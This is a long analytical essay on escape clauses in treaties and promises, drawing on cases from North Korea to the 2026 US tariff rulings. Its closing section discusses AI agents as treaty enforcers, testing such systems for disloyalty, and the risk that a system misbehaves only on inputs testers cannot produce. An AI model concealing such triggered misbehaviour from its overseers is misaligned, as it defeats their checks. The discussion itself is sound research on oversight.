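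American hostility was real, but it was partly a response to North Korea's own conduct. The IAEA had found the country in breach of its inspection agreement in 1993, and in 2002 the United States accused it of secretly enriching uranium. If an arbiter had applied Article 62's rule against relying on one's own breach, North Korea would have had a weak case.

North Korea also claimed it did not need to wait the required three months. It had given notice in March 1993 and suspended that notice a day before it would have taken effect, so it argued that only one day remained. Other states disputed this, and the IAEA's board referred the matter to the Security Council in February 2003, which did not rule on the withdrawal. Later conferences of the treaty's members avoided deciding whether North Korea was still a member.

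When North Korea withdrew, it said it had no intention of making nuclear weapons. It tested one in October 2006, and the Security Council demanded that it retract its withdrawal. The test is the strongest evidence of pretext in the three cases, because it contradicted North Korea's own account. But a government can fear an attack and want a bomb at the same time. The test shows that North Korea misrepresented its plans or changed them, but not that it invented its fear of attack.

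### Landmines on Russia's border

In 2025 Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania, Finland and Poland announced they were leaving the Ottawa Convention, the 1997 treaty that bans anti-personnel landmines. In March the defence ministers of Poland and the three Baltic states said that security in the region had fundamentally deteriorated and that the military threat to NATO members bordering Russia and Belarus had grown. Their evidence was public. Russia, which had never joined the convention, had invaded Ukraine in 2022 and was using mines there. The withdrawals took effect between December 2025 and February 2026.

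A state may leave the convention on six months' notice if it fully explains its reasons, but it does not have to show that circumstances have changed. The five governments still argued as though they had to meet a trigger, probably because they wanted other states' approval.

Few critics denied that Russia had become more dangerous. The International Committee of the Red Cross and anti-mine campaigners argued instead that the threat did not justify mines, which continue to kill civilians long after a war. The United Nations Secretary-General also objected to the withdrawals. Norway, which also borders Russia, stayed in the convention and said it regretted Finland's decision. Its choice suggests that a government could accept the same facts without concluding that it had to leave the convention, though Norway may face a smaller threat.

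A comparison of this kind cannot settle the matter because what counts as a threat depends partly on a country's resources and aversion to risk, as Pinchis-Paulsen, Saggi and Mavroidis (2024) explain in *The National Security Exception at the WTO*. They give Poland as an example of a country that might legitimately be more cautious because its borders have changed repeatedly. If the trigger is a grave threat *to the promisor*, two honest governments can reach different conclusions from the same satellite images.

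The convention also appears to have bound Ukraine wrongly. If a state is fighting a war when its six months' notice runs out, its withdrawal does not take effect until the war ends. Ukraine had far better evidence of changed circumstances than the other five, but could not leave while it was fighting, so in July 2025 it announced that it was suspending the convention. Critics replied that the convention does not provide for suspension. Whether the rule bound Ukraine wrongly depends on whether the ban was meant to apply to states at war, and its drafters evidently thought that it was.

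### Claims that nobody disputed

Famous treaty exits are a poor sample because people tend to remember the disputed ones. Kulaga describes less contentious claims. In 2001 Poland claimed that its new constitution was a fundamental change of circumstances that ended seven treaties on cultural and scientific cooperation. Cambodia and Mongolia expressly accepted the claim, and Laos, Russia, Ukraine and Belarus did not object. Cuba agreed that its treaty had ended but gave other reasons. The Philippines similarly accepted that a trade agreement with East Germany had lapsed when that country ceased to exist.

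A promisee's acceptance of a claim that circumstances have changed is probably the best evidence in these records that the claim is true, since the promisee normally has a reason to object. It is weaker evidence when the promisee has stopped caring, and few governments would fight over a cultural exchange programme from the 1970s. These claims suggest that promisors often invoke changed circumstances to end agreements that nobody wants, but they provide no evidence about promises that have become burdensome to keep.

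At the other extreme, Kenya's National Assembly voted in 2013 to urge withdrawal from the International Criminal Court, arguing that a change of government was a fundamental change of circumstances. The new president and his deputy were facing charges there. Kenya did not leave, so a count of completed withdrawals would omit this episode.

### Seventy quiet years of Article XXI

GATT's security exception provides a longer record. Van den Bossche and Akpofure (2020), in *The Use and Abuse of the National Security Exception*, write that governments showed self-restraint between 1948 and 2016, explicitly invoking the exception only a few times and seldom going to dispute settlement over it. Between September 2016 and 2020, WTO members filed seven cases that involved national security, if the many complaints about American steel and aluminium tariffs count as one. Critics of self-judgment can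 cite these cases, though its defenders can still point to the nearly seven decades before them.

*The Conundrum of the Essential Security Exception* (2024) lists early cases in which governments tested the limits of the exception. In 1961 Ghana defended its boycott of Portuguese goods by saying that each state was the sole judge of its own security and that a potential danger was enough. In 1975 Sweden restricted shoe imports, saying that it might need its own shoe factories in a war. Other governments doubted this justification, and Sweden lifted most of the restrictions in 1977. Social pressure may have contributed to that decision, but by then Sweden had protected its shoemakers for well over a year.

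Abe (2024), in *Security Exception Clauses in Post-Globalization*, gives a less flattering explanation for why there were so few disputes over the clause. The Soviet Union and the People's Republic of China were outside GATT during the Cold War, so Western governments could restrict trade with their main adversaries without needing an exception. Their GATT promises therefore did not cover the cases where they would have been most tempted to break them. GATT also required consensus to set up a panel, so a government could block a complaint against itself. Abe finds only two cases before 1995 in which a GATT body made any decision about the clause. In the first, in 1949, the members rejected Czechoslovakia's complaint about American export controls by 17 votes to 1, with three abstentions. Abe regards this as a political decision rather than a legal ruling.

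The number of invocations therefore cannot measure restraint. Suppose that governments claim release in 2% of periods. Genuine emergencies might arise in 2% of periods, with nobody making a false claim. Alternatively, genuine emergencies might arise in 0.5% of periods and temptations in 30%, with governments resisting 95% of the temptations. All the claims would be genuine in the first case, but only a quarter would be in the second, despite the governments' restraint. Governments may also have broken their promises in other ways. They had far more convenient tools for protecting an industry, as the popularity of antidumping duties showed.

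The increase since 2016 is just as ambiguous. China and Russia had joined the WTO by then, so conflicts that once lay outside the trade rules now fell under them. The WTO also sets up a panel unless every member opposes it, so a government that breaks the rules has more need of a legal defence. Still, some of the new claims relied on a very broad idea of security. In February 2018 the US Department of Commerce found that imports of steel and aluminium were harming the economy, and therefore national security as American law defined it. The United States then imposed duties of 25% on steel and 10% on aluminium.

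Panels have reviewed four groups of claims and rejected two outright, both made by the United States, which appealed, as the Hinrich Foundation's *Testing the limits of WTO security exceptions* records. Third World Network notes that the same three panellists wrote all four reports in the metals dispute, so these are hardly four independent opinions. Governments also bring complaints when they think they can win, so bad claims are probably less common among those that nobody challenged.

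### A surge in security notices

Steil and Harding (2024), in *Soaring Abuse of "National Security" Exceptions Has Wrecked the Multilateral Trading System*, count notices to the WTO in which governments gave national security as a reason for a proposed technical regulation. The number reached a record 95 in 2024, and 66 of these came from lower-income and lower-middle-income countries, which had filed almost none in 2019. Until 2017 such notices typically concerned weapons, chemicals for explosives or equipment for jamming signals. More recent ones cover cocoa beans, alcoholic drinks, animal feed and doorframes.

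The list includes doorframes, which are hard to connect with national survival, so it is good evidence that governments use the word "security" loosely. It is weaker evidence that they use it opportunistically to release themselves from promises, because a government files these notices to tell others about a planned regulation, not to defend a breach under Article XXI. The WTO's agreement on technical regulations also accepts national security as a legitimate aim, so a government that cites it may not be breaking any promise. Some of the increase may come from officials who tick every available box on a form.

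Pinchis-Paulsen and colleagues suggest checking a government's stated aim against the measure it chooses. A subsidy usually raises domestic production at a lower cost than a tariff, because consumers can still buy at the world price, but a tariff works better for reducing reliance on imports. In their simple example, domestic supply is *p*/2 and demand is *a* − *p*/2, where *p* is the price. A tariff of *t* reduces imports by *t*, while a subsidy of the same size reduces them by only *t*/2. If a government says it only needs working steel mills but taxes foreign steel, its choice of measure gives reason to doubt that explanation.

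The same check would help the community. If the power says it needs transport but takes farmland, that choice is evidence against its explanation. However, a careful government can choose an explanation that fits the measure it already wanted. Pinchis-Paulsen and colleagues also accept that the same measure may serve either security or protection.

### Derogations and declared emergencies

Some human rights treaties let a government derogate from (temporarily suspend) certain rights during an emergency that threatens the life of the nation. The government must notify the other parties, which produces a written record. Emilie Hafner-Burton, Laurence Helfer and Christopher Fariss examined this record in *Emergency and Escape* (2011), using data on derogations and states of emergency worldwide from 1976 to 2007.

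They found that stable democracies and countries with strong courts were the most likely to derogate. They argue that these governments answer to judges and voters, and that a formal derogation gives them time and legal cover to deal with a crisis. A dictator who controls the courts can imprison opponents without formally derogating. The governments that claim release most openly may therefore be among the more law-abiding, and a low number of claims may be a bad sign.

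This is encouraging about governments that can be held to account at home, but the data do not show whether each emergency was real. Outsiders have occasionally found that an emergency was not. The Greek colonels who seized power in 1967 suspended rights and claimed to be preventing a communist takeover. The European Commission of Human Rights examined the evidence and concluded in 1969 that no emergency threatened the life of the nation. Greece withdrew from the Council of Europe, the organisation behind the human rights convention, before the other members could suspend it.

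Christian Bjørnskov and Stefan Voigt studied natural disasters, which a government cannot easily invent. In *Emergencies: On the Misuse of Government Powers* (2022), they compared the emergency provisions that about nine in ten constitutions contain. They found that the more advantages these provisions gave the executive, the more people died in disasters of similar severity. They had not expected this result, and thought the most plausible explanation was that governments used disasters as a pretext to increase their power. They also found that human rights suffered more where emergencies were easier to declare.

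If they are right, a promisor can misuse a trigger that really has been met. An earthquake may justify some emergency measures and be a pretext for others, just as a real invasion might give the power an excuse to take the community's library along with its trucks. But the evidence for pretext is indirect, because we can't tell from deaths in a flood what a minister believed when she signed the decree. Countries that give their leaders sweeping powers may also have worse hospitals or more corrupt building inspectors, and statistical controls may not remove all such differences.

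## Whether any judge can bind a dominant power

The comparisons so far mostly assume that the power obeys when an arbiter refuses release, but a dominant power may simply ignore the refusal.

### Ignoring the verdict

In the invented example, the power makes false claims in 28.5% of periods. The arbiter grants a tenth of them and refuses the rest, or 25.65% of periods. If the power obeys only 30% of refusals, it takes the assets anyway in about 18% of periods, and opportunistic release rises from 2.85% to about 20.8%. The power also ignores most of the arbiter's mistaken refusals, so wrongful holding falls from 1% to 0.3%.

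The expected harm over a hundred periods is now about 20.8 + 0.3*k*, where *k* is again how bad a wrongful holding is relative to an opportunistic release. If *k* is 1, an arbiter whom the power always obeys does 24.65 units less harm than self-judgment. If the power obeys 30% of the time, the difference falls to about 7.4 units.

Even if the power ignores most verdicts, the arbiter is still better than self-judgment for the same values of *k*, up to about 26, because disobedience reduces the good and the harm that the arbiter does in the same proportion. Disobedience is therefore not a reason to let the power judge for itself, although the arbiter may no longer be worth the fees.

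The power may obey some refusals more readily than others. Suppose it respects a fixed trigger 60% of the time, because anyone can check the satellite count, but obeys the arbiter only 30% of the time. The trigger's expected harm is then about 11.7 + 1.2*k*, which is lower than the arbiter's when *k* is below about 10, up from 2.3. Defying the arbiter only in real emergencies would improve the outcome, because it would eliminate wrongful holding and leave opportunistic release at 2.85%.

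### Cuba

When the United States went to war with Spain over Cuba in 1898, Congress promised to leave Cuba to its people once the island was at peace. In 1901, with American troops still there, Congress set its terms for leaving in the Platt Amendment. Cuba had to let the United States intervene to preserve Cuban independence and to maintain "a government adequate for the protection of life, property, and individual liberty". Cuba's constitutional convention reluctantly agreed, and a treaty of 1903 repeated the terms. The text did not name a judge of when intervention was justified. Elihu Root, the American Secretary of War, assured the Cubans that the clause did not permit meddling in their government's ordinary affairs, but this was never added to the text.

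In August 1906 Cuban Liberals rebelled over a rigged election, and President Tomás Estrada Palma asked Washington for help. President Theodore Roosevelt did not want another occupation and sent two officials to mediate. They proposed a compromise that would have kept Estrada Palma in office, but he resigned along with his cabinet. The Cuban Congress failed to choose a successor, and on 29 September William Howard Taft, one of the mediators, proclaimed a provisional American government, which lasted until January 1909.

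In the American view, the trigger was plainly met because Cuba had no government and its last president had asked for intervention. Cuban critics replied that the clause had helped to create the emergency. Estrada Palma could refuse to compromise because he preferred an American occupation to a Liberal government, and the rebels could pressure Washington by threatening foreign-owned property. Both views may be right. The United States did not invent the crisis, but if it had, no Cuban institution could have overruled its decision to intervene.

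The settlement could create a similar incentive inside the community. A faction that wants to rejoin the power might start riots near the border, hoping the power will call them a grave threat. The promise's trigger should therefore exclude unrest among the community's own members.

### Cyprus

Under the 1960 Treaty of Guarantee, Britain, Greece and Turkey guaranteed the independence and constitution of Cyprus, a new republic with a Greek majority and a Turkish minority. If anyone breached the treaty, the guarantors had to consult one another. If they could not act together, each could act alone "with the sole aim of re-establishing the state of affairs" that the treaty had created.

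On 15 July 1974 officers backed by Greece's military government overthrew the Cypriot president and installed a supporter of union with Greece. Turkey asked Britain to intervene jointly, Britain declined, and Turkish troops landed on 20 July. The new president resigned three days later. Peace talks in Geneva failed, and in August a second Turkish offensive took more than a third of the island. Most Greek Cypriots living there fled or had to leave.

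Turkey argued that the coup had breached the treaty and that consultation had failed. It said that "action" must include force, since no state needs a treaty right to protest. It added that the constitution had stopped protecting Turkish Cypriots when power-sharing collapsed in 1963. Greece and Cyprus replied that the United Nations Charter forbids such force and prevails over other treaties. They also argued that Turkey had divided the island instead of restoring the 1960 order.

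The second objection is strong against the August offensive, which came after the coup had collapsed. The first landing is harder to judge. The Security Council demanded an end to foreign intervention, but asked for the withdrawal only of troops present "otherwise than under the authority of international agreements". The parties disputed whether an agreement authorised the Turkish troops, and the treaty provided no arbiter. A power would be acting in much the same way if it borrowed the community's trucks during a real invasion and then kept the community's farmland for fifty years.

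### Russia and the Black Sea

When Russia tried to decide for itself that it was released from a treaty obligation, it faced opponents of comparable power. The 1856 Treaty of Paris, which ended the Crimean War, barred Russia and the Ottoman Empire from keeping war fleets or naval arsenals on the Black Sea. On 31 October 1870, while France was losing a war to Prussia, the Russian foreign minister, Alexander Gorchakov, announced that Russia no longer considered itself bound by this restriction. He said that other states had breached the 1856 settlement and that the arrival of armoured warships had made the restriction more dangerous for Russia.

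Lord Granville, the British foreign secretary, objected that if one party could decide alone whether such complaints were justified, every treaty would depend on the discretion of each state that signed it. He did not argue over the merits of these complaints. A British envoy told the Prussian chancellor, Otto von Bismarck, that Britain might go to war even without allies. Bismarck proposed a conference in London, and on 17 January 1871 Russia joined the other powers in declaring that no state can free itself from a treaty without the consent of the other parties.

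Two months later the conference abolished the Black Sea clauses, as Russia wanted. But Russia had to ask for its release and make a modest concession, which gave the sultan a limited right to open the Turkish straits to friendly warships in peacetime. The result resembles release by consent, though a sceptic could call the declaration a way of saving face.

The declaration did little to restrain Russia when its rivals were less interested. In 1886 Russia ended the free-port status it had announced for Batum in an 1878 treaty. Britain protested, citing the principle of 1871, but Russia did not give way.

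### Defying one court and disabling another

The United States responded to the Nicaragua case by withdrawing its consent to the jurisdiction of the International Court of Justice. In April 1984, three days before Nicaragua sued, it told the Court that it no longer accepted jurisdiction over Central American disputes. It had promised in 1946 to give six months' notice of such a change, and the Court held it to that promise. The United States left the proceedings in January 1985, and that October it ended its general acceptance of compulsory jurisdiction.

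After the Court ruled against it in June 1986, the United States vetoed Security Council resolutions calling for compliance. That year Congress approved another $100 million for the Nicaraguan rebels. Nicaragua's next government needed American aid and dropped its claim for compensation in 1991. The notice period had allowed the Court to reach a verdict, but nothing made the United States obey it.

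The United States instead disabled the WTO's Appellate Body, which heard appeals from panels. The WTO appointed the body's seven members by consensus, so any government could block an appointment. The United States blocked a reappointment in 2016 and then every appointment from 2017. It complained that the Appellate Body exceeded its powers, missed its deadlines and treated its own rulings as precedents. Some other governments shared parts of this complaint. In December 2019 the number of members fell below the three needed to hear an appeal.

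A panel report cannot take effect while an appeal is pending, so a government that loses can now leave the dispute unresolved by appealing "into the void". The United States did this with the 2022 rulings on its metal tariffs and Hong Kong origin labels, and Saudi Arabia, India and Indonesia have done it too. By disabling the appeals body, the strongest member also gave weaker members a way to avoid their obligations. The European Union, China and other governments created a substitute appeal procedure in 2020, but it binds only the members that join, and the United States has not joined.

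For the same reason, the settlement needs to avoid appointments by consensus. The named substitutes suggested earlier would help for a while, but a fifty-year promise may outlast them all. An outside body should therefore be able to appoint new ones without the dominant power's agreement.

### Judges inside the state

A power that ignores foreign courts may still obey its own, but those courts may leave the decision to the executive. In *Martin v. Mott* (1827), a militiaman who had refused to serve in the War of 1812 argued, among other things, that the legal conditions for calling out the militia had not been met. The US Supreme Court held that the authority to decide whether the emergency had arisen "belongs exclusively to the President" and that his decision was conclusive. Justice Joseph Story reasoned that soldiers must obey promptly and that the evidence might be secret. He relied on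 elections and a watchful Congress to prevent abuse. The departing community in the settlement example has no vote in the power's elections and no seats in its legislature.

Nearly two centuries later, in *Trump v. Illinois* (2025), the U.S. Supreme Court left open whether this is still the rule. In October 2025 President Donald Trump called 300 members of the Illinois National Guard into federal service to protect immigration officers and federal property around Chicago. He relied on a law that lets a president call out the Guard if he cannot enforce federal law with "the regular forces". A district court blocked the deployment, and the government asked the Supreme Court to suspend that order.

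The Court refused on 23 December. It concluded that "regular forces" probably means the military, so the statute probably applies only where the military could legally enforce the laws. The government had not identified any authority for the military to do so in Illinois. In this preliminary ruling, the majority said it did not address whether courts may review the president's findings, so it did not decide whether the violence in Chicago was serious enough.

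Justice Samuel Alito, in a dissent that Justice Clarence Thomas joined, argued that *Martin* suggests courts must accept the president's determination. He also thought the evidence of attacks on officers justified the deployment even without deference. Justice Brett Kavanaugh agreed with the result because the president did not appear to have determined that the military was inadequate, but he thought the president would have great discretion in deciding that. The lower courts had examined the facts themselves. NPR reported that two of them rejected the claim that the protests were a "rebellion or danger of rebellion", another ground for calling out the Guard.

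Trump's emergency tariffs of 2025 raised a similar question on a much larger scale. The International Emergency Economic Powers Act of 1977 gives the president economic powers after he declares an emergency over an "unusual and extraordinary threat" from abroad. Trump declared emergencies over illegal drugs and trade deficits and imposed tariffs on imports from almost every country. The tariffs applied despite existing trade agreements, so the declarations also let the United States escape promises to other states.

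In *Learning Resources, Inc. v. Trump* (2026), six of the nine U.S. Supreme Court justices held that the Act does not authorise tariffs, because a power to "regulate" imports does not include a power to tax them. They did not decide whether the drug trade or the trade deficits were real emergencies. In a part of his opinion that only two other justices joined, Chief Justice John Roberts noted the government's claim that no court could review a declaration of emergency. He used the claim to show how much power the government's reading would give the president, and did not rule on it. He also noted that dozens of emergencies under the Act remain in force, including one declared more than four decades ago over the Iranian hostage crisis.

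The Supreme Court ruled against the government even though the government had told it that the tariffs would reduce the national deficit by $4 trillion. But the Congressional Research Service's *Supreme Court Rules Against Tariffs* (2026) explains that the lower courts had paused their own rulings, so the tariffs stayed in force until the Supreme Court decided on 20 February 2026, about a year after Trump announced the first of them.

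Hours later, Trump turned to Section 122 of the Trade Act of 1974, which allows tariffs of up to 15% for 150 days to deal with "large and serious" balance-of-payments deficits. Reason's *In New Tariff Cases, Trump Asserts 'Unreviewable' Power* (2026) describes the government's claim that courts could not review this trigger either. On 7 May, in *State of Oregon v. United States* (2026), a divided panel of the U.S. Court of International Trade ruled against the new 10% tariff.

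The trade court came closer to reviewing the trigger. Mondaq's *Court Of International Trade Holds Section 122 Tariffs Unlawful* (2026) reports that the judges accepted every factual statement in the president's proclamation as true, but held that the deficits he listed were not the kind Congress had meant in 1974. An arbiter in the settlement example could similarly accept that the neighbour had hired thousands of customs guards and still rule that they were not an army.

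The ruling protected only two companies and the state of Washington. The government appealed the next day, and ABC News' *Appeals court says U.S. government can keep collecting 10% tariffs for now* (2026) reports that on 11 June a court let it keep collecting the tariff during the litigation. The tariff was due to expire on 24 July anyway because of the 150-day limit. Refunds can take longer still. Law360's *CIT Can't Order Universal Tariff Refunds, Gov't Tells Fed. Circ* reports that the government has also contested an order to refund every importer who paid illegal tariffs.

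In these cases, the Supreme Court and the trade court restrained the president by interpreting the law, without deciding whether he had judged the danger correctly. This suggests that the community should limit what the power may do in an emergency, as well as define what counts as one. A judge who would never question whether the neighbour is dangerous might still rule that permission to borrow trucks does not extend to taking farmland.

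### When powerful states obey

Two WTO disputes show how much a promisee's strength can matter. In 2002 the United States used the WTO's escape clause to impose steel tariffs of up to 30%. The Appellate Body ruled in November 2003 that the United States had not met the clause's conditions, and the European Union prepared to retaliate against about $2.2 billion of American exports. President George W. Bush lifted the tariffs within a month. In 2005 Antigua, a small Caribbean state, won a case over American restrictions on online gambling. It later received permission to retaliate by up to $21 million a year, but the United States kept the restrictions. American companies that bought steel had also opposed the tariffs, so the threat of retaliation may not explain the whole difference.

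The community in the settlement example is more like Antigua than the European Union. It could ask one of the dominant power's rivals to guarantee the promise and punish a breach, but the rival would have interests of its own. The powers that objected to Russia's conduct in 1870 gave it the release it wanted a few months later, and the rival might likewise trade the community's farmland for a better border.

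A promisor may also obey a ruling because it expects to need the other side again. In 1998 the European Court of Human Rights ordered Turkey to compensate Titina Loizidou, a Greek Cypriot who could not reach her land in northern Cyprus. Turkey refused for five years, then paid in December 2003, when it was trying to open membership talks with the European Union. The payment did not return her land, and Turkey probably made it because it wanted other governments' cooperation, not because of Loizidou herself.

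Under Rosendorff and Milner's condition for keeping a promise without an escape clause, the community can do little alone to hold the power to its promise. If the power gains 2 in an average period from the community's future cooperation, and its greatest temptation to break the promise is worth 40, it keeps the promise only if it values the next period at more than about 95% of the present one (40/42). If three other communities offer the same benefit and would also stop cooperating after a breach, the threshold falls to about 83% (40/48). The community would do well to find others that rely on similar promises from the power and agree with them on a common response before it leaves.

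Divided government restrained the American president because domestic courts had authority over his officials and those who paid the tariffs could sue. The payers were American businesses and states, not the foreign governments whose trade agreements he had overridden. Domestic courts have often been less helpful to weaker promisees. An 1867 treaty required three-quarters of the adult men of the Kiowa, Comanche and Apache peoples to agree to any sale of their reservation's land. Congress opened the land to settlers anyway, and in *Lone Wolf v. Hitchcock* (1903) the Supreme Court held that Congress could override the treaty and that judges must presume Congress had acted in good faith.

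The community should therefore give people inside the power a legal interest in the promise. If a bank in the power's capital has lent money against the farmland, it can sue if officials seize the land, and the government may find its own bankers harder to ignore than the community. The power's legislature could still repeal the promise, but it would have to act openly.

Property abroad offers more direct protection, because a court there can order someone other than the promisor to pay. When Iran and the United States agreed in 1981 to end the hostage crisis, they created a tribunal and placed $1 billion of Iranian money in an account in the Netherlands. Iran had to replenish the account whenever the balance fell below $500 million. American claimants received more than $2 billion from the account, despite the hostility between the two governments. In the 1990s, however, Iran let the balance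 fall below the minimum.

In the settlement example, a deposit abroad would work the same way. But Iran was the weaker party, and most of its money was already frozen when it agreed to the account. A dominant power may refuse to deposit enough to cover the farmland. The community could also move its own pension fund abroad before it leaves, which might be easier than persuading the power to deposit its own money. Automated enforcement would need a similar safeguard, because a lock wouldn't protect the community if the power could override it.

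### What an ignored verdict can still do

A ruling can help others act against a dominant power even if the power ignores it. Suppose five trading partners could force the power to return the farmland, but only if all of them joined a boycott. If each examines the evidence separately and has a 70% chance of concluding that the power broke its promise, the chance that all five do so is only about 17%. Now suppose they have agreed to rely on an arbiter's ruling, and each has a 90% chance of keeping that agreement if the arbiter rules against the power. After such a ruling, the chance that all five join is about 59%.

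Even if a verdict adds no new facts, it helps each partner predict what the others will do, provided they trust the judge and the verdict is final. An appeal "into the void", to an appeals body that cannot hear it, weakens both the legal effect of a panel's ruling and its value as a signal, because the losing government can say that the dispute is still open. The Security Council's careful wording about troops in Cyprus gave other governments less basis for acting together than a clear finding would have.

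Agreement among other states does not always change the outcome. In November 1986 the United Nations General Assembly voted 94 to 3, with 47 abstentions, to call for compliance with the Nicaragua ruling. Congress ended American military aid to the rebels in 1988, but a scandal over secret arms sales to Iran probably contributed more to that decision. In 1983 the Security Council declared the new Turkish Cypriot state legally invalid, and only Turkey has recognised it. The lack of recognition has isolated northern Cyprus for decades, but most of the land has not been returned.

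The coordination argument therefore gives the community a good reason to want a public verdict, even if the power may ignore it, but not to accept a verdict in place of a deposit. A boycott would also hurt the trading partners, who may end it once their own businesses complain.

### How strict the promise can be

Economic theory offers a more exact way to think about the link between penalties and promises. Halac and Yared (2022), in *Fiscal Rules and Discretion Under Limited Enforcement*, study a government that can always break its borrowing limit and obeys only to avoid a penalty. The government alone knows its need, *θ*, and chooses how much to borrow, *b*. It also cares less about the future than society does. It will stay at a limit *b*\* only if, for every larger amount *b*,

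*θ*[*U*(*ω* + *b*) − *U*(*ω* + *b*\*)] + *βδ*[*V*(*b*) − *V*(*b*\*)] ≤ *βδP*.

Here *U* is the value of spending now, *ω* is the government's existing resources, *V* is the value of what remains for the future, and *P* is the largest penalty available for borrowing *b*. The discount factor *δ* applies to everyone, while *β*, which is less than 1, is the government's extra bias towards the present. The left side is what the government gains by breaking the limit, and the right side is what it loses from the penalty. A larger need increases the gain but not the penalty.

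Halac and Yared show that, under certain assumptions about how needs are distributed, the best rule is a limit backed by the largest available penalty. If penalties are too weak to enforce the ideal limit, the best limit is looser. As the largest penalty increases, the best limit becomes stricter and the government breaks it less often. Countries often set limits they cannot fully enforce, and governments comply with their fiscal limits only about half the time, according to International Monetary Fund figures that Halac and Yared cite.

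In a simplified version for the settlement, suppose the power's loss from having less than it wants is the square of the shortfall in percentage points, and that in its worst emergency it wants 70% of the community's assets. If the largest available penalty is a loss of 900, the power will tolerate a shortfall of up to 30 points, because 30² is 900. The lowest limit it will always obey is therefore 40%. A penalty of 2,500 would lower that limit to 20%, and the 5% limit suggested earlier would need a penalty of 4,225.

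The community could still set a 20% limit with a penalty of only 900. The power would obey the limit until it wanted more than 50% of the assets, and would then break it and accept the penalty. Halac and Yared find that such a rule can be best if penalties are weak and extreme needs are fairly rare, because it imposes more discipline the rest of the time. A breach in a severe emergency is therefore expected and does not necessarily mean the rule has failed.

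Halac and Yared's result depends partly on penalties hurting society as well as the government, as a boycott hurts the countries that impose it. They note that if penalties hurt only the government and covered a wide enough range, the best rule would use intermediate penalties and achieve the ideal outcome. Forfeiting a deposit comes closer to that kind of penalty, because the money goes to the community or a charity instead of being wasted. The community should therefore bargain for a larger deposit before it insists on a lower limit.

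## Whether an AI enforcer would read the trigger neutrally

A dominant power can ignore an arbiter because its soldiers and officials still obey its orders. That could change if AI systems took over much of their work. Suppose the power in the settlement example runs its transport and border posts through AI systems, and the settlement requires those systems to refuse any order to take the community's assets unless a grave threat has arisen. A refusal would stop the seizure, whereas an arbiter could only condemn it. But an AI enforcer of this kind has to interpret the trigger before it can apply the promise, and the community would depend on its reading even more than on an arbiter's.

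### A judge that stays the same

Human judges retire, die and change their minds, and whoever appoints their successors can change the court. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman (2023) argue in *AGI and Lock-in* that artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can do any task at least as well and as cheaply as a person, could remove this problem. An institution could store its founding goal as one or more AI minds, which can answer questions that a text leaves open. In each unclear case, it would start a fresh copy of the original mind, so that the values had no time to drift, then explain the situation and ask for a judgment. The community and the power could therefore choose a judge before the departure and consult the same judge fifty years later.

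The copy would still have to learn what had happened in those fifty years, and how those events were described could affect its answer. Finnveden and colleagues suggest starting many copies and giving each a different summary, with the evidence and arguments in a different order. If the copies disagree, the presentation has probably influenced them. Copies that know less can also check those that know more. If a copy hears a fair summary of a better-informed copy's reasoning and is confident that the reasoning breaks a rule the original never wanted broken, the better-informed copy may have drifted. When disagreements persist, a cautious institution can choose an option that is imperfect but not catastrophic, such as lending the power a few trucks for a week.

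The systems that do the daily work would only need to predict this judge's decisions and ask when unsure. Other AI systems would test them in simulated emergencies and examine their internal computations for signs of disloyalty. Finnveden and colleagues concede that a system might misbehave only on an input that the testers could not produce, such as the factors of an enormous number. They would supervise a system whenever it encountered something unprecedented.

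They claim only that all this is feasible, and only if developers first learn to give AI systems reliable goals, which nobody yet knows how to do. They also have in mind an institution that wants to preserve its own goal, whereas the community needs the power's systems to preserve a goal that the power may come to regret.

### Two ways to read a treaty

*Treaty-Following AI*, an article on AI and international law, considers a case closer to the settlement. It proposes that governments use AI agents, which are systems that carry out instructions with little supervision. The agents would obey their government unless an order would breach a designated treaty, so a state could assure others that its agents would refuse an order to cheat. Only the states would be parties to the treaty, and it would limit their agents as a speed limiter limits a car.

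The article describes two ways for such agents to interpret a treaty. They could apply the ordinary rules in Articles 31 to 33 of the Vienna Convention:

1. The agent starts with the ordinary meaning of the words, read in good faith, in context and in light of the treaty's purpose.
2. It considers the parties' later agreements, how they have applied the treaty in practice, and other relevant rules of international law.
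3. If the meaning is still ambiguous or leads to an absurd result, it looks at the negotiating records and the circumstances in which the parties made the treaty.

In the settlement example, an agent would ask what "grave threat" ordinarily means, note that the promise exists to protect the community's assets, and check whether both sides treated earlier military exercises as threats. It might struggle to find the negotiating records, which are often scattered or closed. It could also spend a very long time searching other treaties for relevant rules.

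A harder problem arises when several readings are acceptable. A neutral judge would look for the best one, whereas a government's lawyer looks for a defensible one that suits the client. *Treaty-Following AI* says states are unlikely to use agents that give their own interests no weight, and suggests that the parties might tolerate small differences. With a dominant power, this concession gives up a lot of protection. An enforcer that accepts any defensible reading protects the community only about as well as a good-faith review does. Such an enforcer would stop the power from spending the pension fund on a stadium, but would probably let it take all the farmland for army training.

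Alternatively, the parties could write their own rules of interpretation and appoint their own interpreter. Article 31(4) of the Vienna Convention lets them give a term a special meaning, so they could define "grave threat" in as much detail as they liked. They could also create a human tribunal whose rulings the agents must follow. The tribunal could rule in advance on hypothetical cases, such as a cyberattack, a border riot and an exercise with 35,000 soldiers, which would give the agents precedents to apply in the first hour of a real crisis.

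The community should prefer this arrangement, because people both sides chose would decide what the promise means, and the agents would mainly add speed. The power could still try to capture the tribunal, as with any arbiter, and the tribunal might drift from what the parties intended. *Treaty-Following AI* also accepts that today's agents are too unreliable for either approach.

*Should we make grand deals about post-AGI outcomes?*, from the research organisation Forethought, gives a reason to agree on an AI judge early. Some bargains are possible only while neither side knows how events will turn out, just as nobody can insure a house after lightning has struck it. Forethought suggests that advanced AI could act as a "mutually trusted arbiter" for questions that are otherwise hard to resolve, and could help enforce deals that courts would not. Forethought also proposes limiting how much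 anyone could stake on a deal, and allowing the parties to void one that was clearly misconceived when they made it. But the community has little reason to trust an AI judge that the power built.

### A constitution with its own override

The political economist Andy Hall explains in *The Enlightened Absolutists* (2026) why a promisor's control over its own AI matters. He criticises the constitution that the AI company Anthropic published for its Claude models. Under it, Claude must not help anyone, expressly including Anthropic, concentrate power illegitimately. Hall calls the document thoughtful, but objects that Anthropic writes, interprets and enforces it, and can rewrite it. In his view it "contains its own override", because the company could even train Claude to approve of anything the company did.

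Hall compared the company to Frederick the Great, the eighteenth-century Prussian king who favoured religious tolerance and a free press but left no institutions that bound his successors. Hall thought the guidelines OpenAI and Google had written for their models had the same weakness.

He was criticising a company's rules for its own product, and nobody had given up land in reliance on those rules. But a power that supplied the settlement's enforcer would combine the same roles. It could influence the enforcer's decision through the text, the facts, the training or later amendments, and each needs a different defence.

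### The text

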